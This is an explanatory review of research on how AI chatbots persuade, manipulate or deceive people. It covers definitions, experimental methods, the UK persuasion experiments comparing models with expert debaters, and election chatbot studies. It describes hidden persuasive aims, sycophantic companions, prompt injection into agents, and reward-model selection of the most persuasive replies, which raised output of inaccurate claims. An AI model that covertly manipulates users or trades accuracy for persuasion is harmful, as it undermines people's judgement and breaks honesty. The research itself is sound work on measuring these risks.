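# How AI systems influence people through messages, interfaces and networks

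## What influence through messages means and how it is measured

An AI system influences people through messages when it uses words, voices, images or screen layout to change what they believe, feel or do, without physically acting on anything. Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. LLMs drive chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, an LLM that cannot unlock a door itself may be able to persuade the caretaker to unlock it by writing to him.

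An AI system can influence people by sending them messages, but it can also work through an interface, for instance by choosing which product appears at the top of a list, or through a network, by running accounts that post comments or send email. In each case the result depends on what a person decides to do, so how much the influence matters depends on how the system treats that person's judgement, how much it sways each person, and how many people it reaches.

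### Channels and those who steer them

A channel is the route by which the system reaches a person. The aim of a message may come from the developer that trained the model, a customer that pays to use it, an outside attacker who has tampered with it, or the model itself, when training has given it a tendency that nobody chose. The recipient usually sees little beyond the message.

- In one-to-one chat, the developer steers through training and a paying customer through standing instructions to the model; the user sees the replies but neither the training nor the instructions.
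- On the phone or in a video call, a paying customer or an attacker may be steering, and the target hears a voice or sees a face without being able to tell whether it belongs to the person it resembles, or to any person.
- In the inbox, where customers and attackers both operate, the target sees a sender's name and a text but not who or what wrote it, or how many other people received a version of their own.
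- In a social feed, the platform's developer steers through the ranking of posts and an outside operator through accounts that pose as ordinary users; readers see posts and like counts, and cannot see the ranking rule or who runs the accounts.
- In a search or shopping answer, the developer, an advertiser or an attacker who plants text on web pages may tilt the result, and the user sees a short recommendation without the options that it leaves out.
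- With a long-term companion, the developer may profit from hours of use, or the model may have picked up a habit of pleasing; the user sees a familiar character and not the incentive behind it.
- With an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by itself) that has online accounts, the steerer may be the person who set the task, an attacker who slips instructions into what the agent reads, or the model itself; the recipient sees an ordinary email or comment and not the task that produced it.

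In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn that people increasingly rely on AI agents as authorities on political questions, and that an attacker who gained control of such an agent could use this trust to run a mass campaign.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a chatbot's operator wants Ana to move her savings from one fund to another. The chatbot persuades her if it lays out the fees and past returns of both funds, and she can check the figures and say no. It manipulates her if she has said she fears being poor in old age and it brings every reply back to that fear until she signs. It deceives her if it tells her it is a human adviser at her bank. It coerces her if it threatens to show her employer her private messages unless she signs.

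Persuasion works by reasons or information that a person can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. Deception causes a false belief about the world or about who is speaking and why. Coercion compels by threat and does not require a physical body. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) extend the term to threatening language alone. They add that coercion is overt, while manipulation is covert.

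Researchers use these terms differently. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as separate, as above. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead use "persuasion" for any influence directed at a belief or behaviour, treat manipulation as its harmful part, and count deception as a special case of manipulation. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) nests the terms the same way. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology, since what Simon calls persuasion is roughly what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion.

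Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main definitions and the problems with each. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers subliminal cues but excludes a teenager's open nagging for a new phone, which most people would call manipulative. A second account defines manipulation as trickery that induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an exaggerated fear or misplaced guilt, but this also excludes nagging. A third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug only because the doctor would be upset otherwise. This covers nagging but excludes misdirection that involves no pressure. Defining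 manipulation as all non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and a good suit at a job interview. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, have given up on a single definition. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) describes manipulation by its relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

The dispute affects how to classify a common experimental design. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the researchers instructed the model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that this was its purpose. If everything such a model says is true and relevant, it has not manipulated anyone on the pressure account. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether a one-sided choice of facts leaves the listener with a distorted picture. Anyone who requires open intentions must call it manipulation,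 and this includes Akbulut and colleagues, who say rational persuasion "relies on transparent goals". Hiding the aim seems wrong even when the facts are true, because people listen differently to an advocate than to an adviser, though it is less wrong than telling them falsehoods.

Unintended influence poses a further difficulty. An algorithm that tests thousands of screen designs and keeps those that hold users longest may select designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) analyses this possibility for language models and for recommender systems, which select what appears in a feed. It concludes that nobody can rule out such manipulation without an agreed definition and reliable measuring tools. Philosophers have proposed several responses: dropping the requirement of intent, denying that a machine can manipulate,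 using "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blaming the designer for not taking enough care.

### The standard experiment

Chat is the easiest channel to reproduce in a survey, and studies of it share a design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a full example. Each participant receives a random political issue, rates their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in a text box. Participants are then randomly assigned to groups. Most have a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that argues for a fixed position, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the same statements again and afterwards learns what the study was about.

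Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so a difference in their final opinions comes from the conversation. The control group accounts for drift, since people who answer a question twice often give a slightly different answer the second time. Using the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final opinions existed before the conversation.

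The measured effect of a message depends partly on what the control group does. Chen, Kalla and Le showed their control group an unrelated video or a blank page. In the petition study, the control group chatted with the AI about a neutral topic such as recycling, which cancels out any effect of merely chatting with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already leaned to one side. Their effect therefore measures what the model adds to slanted reading, so a smaller effect in their study does not necessarily mean that the model is less persuasive.

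Dropouts can also distort the comparison. If irritated people leave the persuasion group, those who stay will look easier to convince. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

A rating scale also shows only whether someone's opinion changed, not how the message changed it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count the model's manipulative cues separately. They also include tasks in which participants commit money, just as the petition study records signatures, because people can agree with a statement without acting on it.

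### Percentage points and standardised effects

In an invented example, a thousand residents of a town rate the statement "The town should close its centre to private cars". Half of them then chat with a model that argues for the closure, and the other half chat with the same model about recycling.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about closure | 48 | 57 | +9 |
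| Chat about recycling | 48 | 50 | +2 |

Attitudes in the treated group moved 9 points along the 0–100 scale and those in the control group moved 2, so the effect is 7 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported 9. The 7 points are an average, so a few people may have moved by 40 points and many may not have moved at all.

Other studies use a five-point scale, on which a shift of seven points is impossible. To compare them, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If that spread is 28 points in the invented town, the standardised effect, known as Cohen's *d*, is

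*d* = (57 − 50) / 28 = 0.25.

On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, the same *d* of 0.25 is a shift of 0.3 scale points. Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples, which makes almost no difference in a study of a thousand people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used *g* to combine seven studies that measured outcomes differently, some on scales of five to 101 points and others as yes or no. The pooled result was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This figure compares models with human persuaders, so zero means that the two were about equally persuasive, not that the models failed to persuade.

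A standardised effect depends on how spread out the participants' ratings are, as well as on how far they move. If the town study had recruited only undecided residents, with a spread of 14 points, the same seven-point shift would have given a standardised effect of 0.5, twice the actual figure. Studies also differ in which spread they use. The petition study divides each person's change by the standard deviation of the ratings before the conversation.

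The term "percentage points" can also mislead. Chen, Kalla and Le report changes in the share of people who support a policy, which differ from shifts in the average rating. If twenty people out of a hundred move from 45 to 55 and the rest stay put, the average rises by two points, but the share above the midpoint rises by twenty percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they are not directly comparable.

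### Receiving and accepting

All these experiments pay people to take part, so they skip the step of getting people to receive the message, which campaigns cannot skip. The usual account of this step in political science comes from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) summarises his account, in which people can accept or reject a message only if they have received it. Reception depends on how intense the message is and how closely the person follows politics. RAS stands for receive, accept and sample, where "sample" means that people asked for an opinion answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Ratings taken a minute after a chat therefore call for some caution, because the AI's arguments are still fresh.

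The number of people a campaign influences is thus the number it targets, times the share who receive the message, times the effect on those who do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for the last two. In its survey experiment, a chatbot and a human video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. Outside the survey, the researchers showed 8,253 people an advertisement that offered a dollar for a chat with the bot, and only 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two statements to it.

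Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement on YouTube would keep just 1% of its survey effect, or 0.05 percentage points. With 42 million viewers, it would gain 21,000 supporters. If the same 42 million people were invited to chat with the chatbot, about 371,000 would do so, and an effect of 5 points would gain about 18,600 supporters. The chatbot's total is slightly smaller, even though its effect per person is a hundred times larger, because so few people would use it. To get 57,000 supporters from the chatbot, Chen and colleagues had to assume that the invitation would reach 130 million American adults.

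Even this comparison favors the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest guess among the twelve experts consulted, and the median was 14%. At the median, the video would win 294,000 supporters, and its estimated cost per persuaded voter would fall from $100 to about $7, far below the $48 to $74 that Chen and colleagues calculated for chatbots. The comparison also generously assumes that the chatbot's full survey effect would carry over to the real world.

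People can change their opinions without changing their votes. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of his model but conceded that partisans who adopt their leaders' positions give those positions little weight when choosing whom to support.

Newer models do better at the second step. In an experiment that Chen, Kalla and Le ran in August 2025, a conversation with an LLM raised support for the immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human video. But reception still matters more. Doubling the chatbot's effect in the sum above would add 18,600 supporters, while getting 5% of people to chat instead of 0.88% would add more than 86,000. Simon also thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to build a persuasive model, and harder still to change a view that someone already holds. Attention is much easier to get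 when the user starts the exchange and has asked for the reply, as with a search answer, a shopping assistant or a companion, than when a campaign must draw strangers into a conversation.

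## The British experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive

Much of the best evidence on how chatbots change political opinions comes from two linked research programmes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran with university partners. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues varied the features of chatbots to learn which ones make them more persuasive. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI models using the most effective methods with human persuaders, from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters.

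The *Levers* experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The sample had to be this large because the effects of two versions of a chatbot often differ by only a point or two on the 0–100 attitude scale.

### Model size and post-training

If persuasiveness grew quickly with a model's size, measured here by the computation used in its initial training, the owners of the largest models would have a growing advantage. The effect of size is hard to isolate because companies also post-train their models in different, undisclosed ways. The researchers therefore took open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83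 points of persuasion. Across all the models tested, it added 1.59 points. Models that companies had post-trained themselves showed no reliable trend (0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85).

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. The fitted trend predicts a gain of only 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the post-training caused the gain or whether anyone intended it.

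The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion in two ways. The simpler was supervised fine-tuning, which taught models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, each with a known change in the participant's attitude, to predict that change from the conversation so far. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model scored them. The participant saw only the highest-scoring draft, so all of the gain came from selecting replies, with no change to the chatbot itself.

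On the open models, selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. According to the July 2025 preprint, it raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so safeguards on large commercial models would not stop a determined campaign from building a comparable persuader. On commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also regard their gains as a lower bound, because the reward model only compared drafts written under the same instructions.

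### Prompts, personal data and conversation

Instructions alone also affected how persuasive the model was. In each conversation the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only instructed it to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, to cite what other people think, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing (a technique known as deep canvassing). The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. They may still work when people use them, since a listener may not believe in a machine's empathy or personal stories.

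Using personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial rating and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point in any experiment.

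This result conflicts with a widespread fear of "microtargeting", and the wider evidence is mixed, as the overview in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) shows. The most striking contrary figure comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That increase turns an even chance into about 64%, so it is smaller than it sounds. *Sensed but Not Told* describes the result as GPT-4 with demographic information outperforming human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage the model already had over people. The experiment was also small, with a few hundred participants in each condition.

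Other studies are closer to the British result. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that microtargeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so targeting can backfire when the data are wrong.

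Personalisation can only help much if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect they found as a sign that people mostly respond to the same ones. Another possible reason is that a chatbot learns about its user during the conversation, so it gains less from a file of personal details than the writer of a letter would.

Conversation made a larger difference. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found little benefit from interaction. Length may explain part of the difference in the British experiments, since a conversation of several turns contains far more text than a 200-word message.

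| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
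| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Someone running a real campaign would combine these methods. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, post-training and personal data looked most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

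### Claim density and the cost in accuracy

The changes that worked best all led the model to state more facts. The researchers measured this as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of the model with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages by hand. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the method works on claims by other models.

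When prompted to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. In an analysis of all the experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among commercially post-trained models.

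Newer models may state more facts even with the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent, reused a persuasion prompt from the *Levers* experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison is loose because the older figure is an average over many models and prompts.

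Most of the claims in the *Levers* experiments were accurate. The average score was 77 out of 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

- The prompt to supply facts cut the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- That version of GPT-4o, though more persuasive than its predecessor, had a share of accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points lower.
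- The reward model lowered accuracy in the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which did nothing for persuasion, raised it by 4.9.

Larger or newer models were not always more accurate either. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.5 was also 13 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5, which is over two years older.

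In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made 5.6 claims on average, and 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group, compared with about one overall.

This does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research, suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts using weaker material. Two results fit this explanation. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information also did not make it more persuasive. The second result is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the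 share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest chatbot could be.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on the volume of information, a machine that writes almost instantly should be more persuasive than even very skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 participants. The first three used the standard before-and-after design, with typed conversations about ten British policy questions and a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, all given the prompt to supply facts.

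The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Many may have guessed that it was an AI, since it replied with an average of 294 words in under a second.

The human persuaders came from four groups, and the researchers tried to give them a fair chance. The 132 ordinary laypeople earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus for those in the top tenth. Another 87 laypeople had qualified through a tournament of 1,154 people, held in four rounds over three weeks. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten policy positions to argue, so they could choose ones they expected to argue well, and they were paid to research them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

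Everyone except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
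| Tournament winners | £24 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Topics seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Selection and training help people persuade. The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as the ordinary laypeople. But the AI beat every group on all ten topics. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy than among those who already leaned towards it.

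Averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide someone exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

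### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Human chess players have learned from programs that beat them, so perhaps persuaders could do the same. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

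The debaters did change their style. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect came to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement of 1.0 point over their earlier results was within the range of chance. Measured against the AI in each experiment separately, its lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is lower than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

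The other half of the experiment handicapped the AI. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words. The researchers made some of the AI models wait for about as long and write messages of about the same length. Delays are easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day according to how far the model had strayed:

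*target* = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already complete. Suppose *E* is 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

Slowing the AI reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

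Participants' opinions of their conversation partner support the same conclusion. They rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and people found the slowed AI more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Adjusting for the number of claims eliminated the difference in persuasiveness between humans and the unrestricted AI.

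The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that AI is more persuasive because it expresses more conviction than people do. An analysis of the wording in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggested this explanation for why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed paid laypeople at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers. In the British experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

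These results make the volume of information a good explanation, but they do not prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The slowdown changed the length of messages, the waiting time and the number of claims at once, and a participant who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. When the researchers put words and claims into the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but this is still a correlation. A cleaner test would vary length and facts separately, as *Just the Facts* (2026) does with conversations about conspiracy theories. One version of its AI wrote short replies that were dense with claims, while another wrote longer replies with few facts.

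The tie is also slightly awkward for the theory. If an additional 1.6 claims amounted to a 54% increase, the coached debaters were making only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better arguments or used the rest of their words well. The researchers' own analysis tentatively supports this. With the slowed AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance.

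Even if claims do cause persuasion, there are several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The first two explanations are compatible with careful listening, but the third is closer to exploiting a mental shortcut and would count as manipulation on some of the definitions in the previous section. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, though participants were poor at judging the accuracy of what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

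In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says companies and regulators could limit models to human speed and length. This is one of the few countermeasures with direct experimental support. It removed the AI's advantage over coached elite debaters, but the AI was still as persuasive as they were and could talk to any number of people at once. The limit would also make chatbots less useful for people who want a long answer quickly, and it would not bind anyone running their own open model.

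### From opinions to actions

Supplying facts may be better at changing what people think than what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which shares several researchers with the two main programmes, a conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix several techniques did best, at 23.7. Across conditions, the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other eight, so they could have missed a moderate relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

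Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. Claim density therefore seems to explain how AI changes minds, but to be a poor guide to how it mobilises people who already agree.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. This time the prompt told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

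Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the survey, such as stirring emotion or helping them plan the donation. These ratings probably reflect, in part, a general feeling of having been convinced.

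The comparison is fair in that the canvassers worked for a cause they knew well, but having to type may have put them at a disadvantage. The sums were also tiny, and someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might react quite differently to a request for a monthly direct debit.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes, typically ten months after the conversation, most of the effect had gone:

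| Persuader | Effect immediately after (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI still had a small but statistically detectable effect, while the humans had no detectable effect. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

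The decay fits the *Levers* experiments, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An effect of about two points most of a year after a single 14-minute conversation is still notable, and it is hard to explain as inattention or politeness towards the researchers. But it is much smaller than the 13 points participants reported immediately afterwards. A figure between the two is more suitable for estimating the effect of a campaign weeks before an election.

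Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might get used to them. In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same person, while human persuaders did not. The follow-up to the British experiments cannot settle this and, unlike the main experiments, it was not preregistered.

Another limit is that the participants were paid volunteers, so these results too don't reflect how hard it is to get people to start a conversation. The debaters, like the chatbots, were strangers to the participants, so the AI may not be more persuasive than a friend, family doctor or colleague they already trust.

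The restriction to text matters most for the comparison with experts, because it favours whoever writes fastest. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), including the time they spent reading and thinking. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which also prevented people from using prepared answers. People speak several times faster than this, and an AI would have to speak slowly enough for a listener to follow. It would then lose most of its advantage in volume, though it might still have better facts available. The experiments did not test this.

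### Why the earlier meta-analysis found no difference

In a 2025 meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found the two about equally persuasive on average. Their evidence differs from the British evidence in almost every important way, which could explain why the results seem to conflict.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models tested are older. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 compared single written messages, mostly under 200 words, instead of conversations. In a short message that people can read at their own pace, an AI gains nothing from writing quickly and has little room for additional facts. If its advantage comes from the volume of what it writes, it should do about as well as a person in these messages. The slowed AI in the British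 experiment also did about as well as a person.

Two of the five conversational comparisons come from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with a video of a human. A video also avoids the limits of live typing, and the AI and human messages again had similar effects.

Although the average was zero, the studies' results varied, and about three-quarters of that variation was more than chance would produce. In an analysis that considered the type of model, the format and the subject together, AI did clearly worse in single messages than in conversations. That fits the explanation above but supports it only weakly, because twelve results are too few for an analysis with five predictors, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

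Another difference is that most of the people in the earlier studies wrote their messages in advance, whereas the debaters and canvassers had to compose every sentence while a stranger waited. The British results therefore support the claim that recent models instructed to supply facts beat skilled people in live typed conversation, but not the broader claim that AI is more persuasive than people. For prepared texts of equal length, the best available estimate is still that AI and people are equally persuasive, and it comes from studies of models that are now several generations old.

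## Election chatbots and an eight-week test of hidden persuasion

The British participants were paid to discuss policies and had no upcoming vote. In an election, most people already have an opinion of the main candidates, nobody pays them to listen, and rival campaigns compete for their time. Some researchers have therefore run the same kind of experiment during real campaigns. Others have tried to measure what happens when people are free to ignore a chatbot, or do not know it is trying to persuade them.

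### Experiments during three elections

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), by Lin and colleagues, covers the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants explained their preferences in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot. Each American participant then chatted for about six minutes with a bot that argued for a randomly chosen side. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

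A pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters just over two points towards Donald Trump, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports. Bots that argued for a voter's own candidate strengthened that voter's support. In Canada and Poland, bots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points.

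David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 American respondents changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. He added that intentions are not votes. The AFP story, which Vanguard published as *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), also reports that a third of the American effect remained after a month. For Trump supporters, that would leave a shift of about 1.3 points.

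The American effect may be smaller because voters already knew a lot about the candidates. The largest shift came when 500 people talked to bots about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American. If familiarity is the reason, chatbots would matter more in local races and referendums than in presidential elections.

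PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers barred the bots from using facts and evidence. This is better evidence that facts persuade than the British correlation with claim density, because the researchers decided which bots could use facts. But the ban probably also made the bots vaguer and duller to talk to, so the missing facts may not account for the whole drop.

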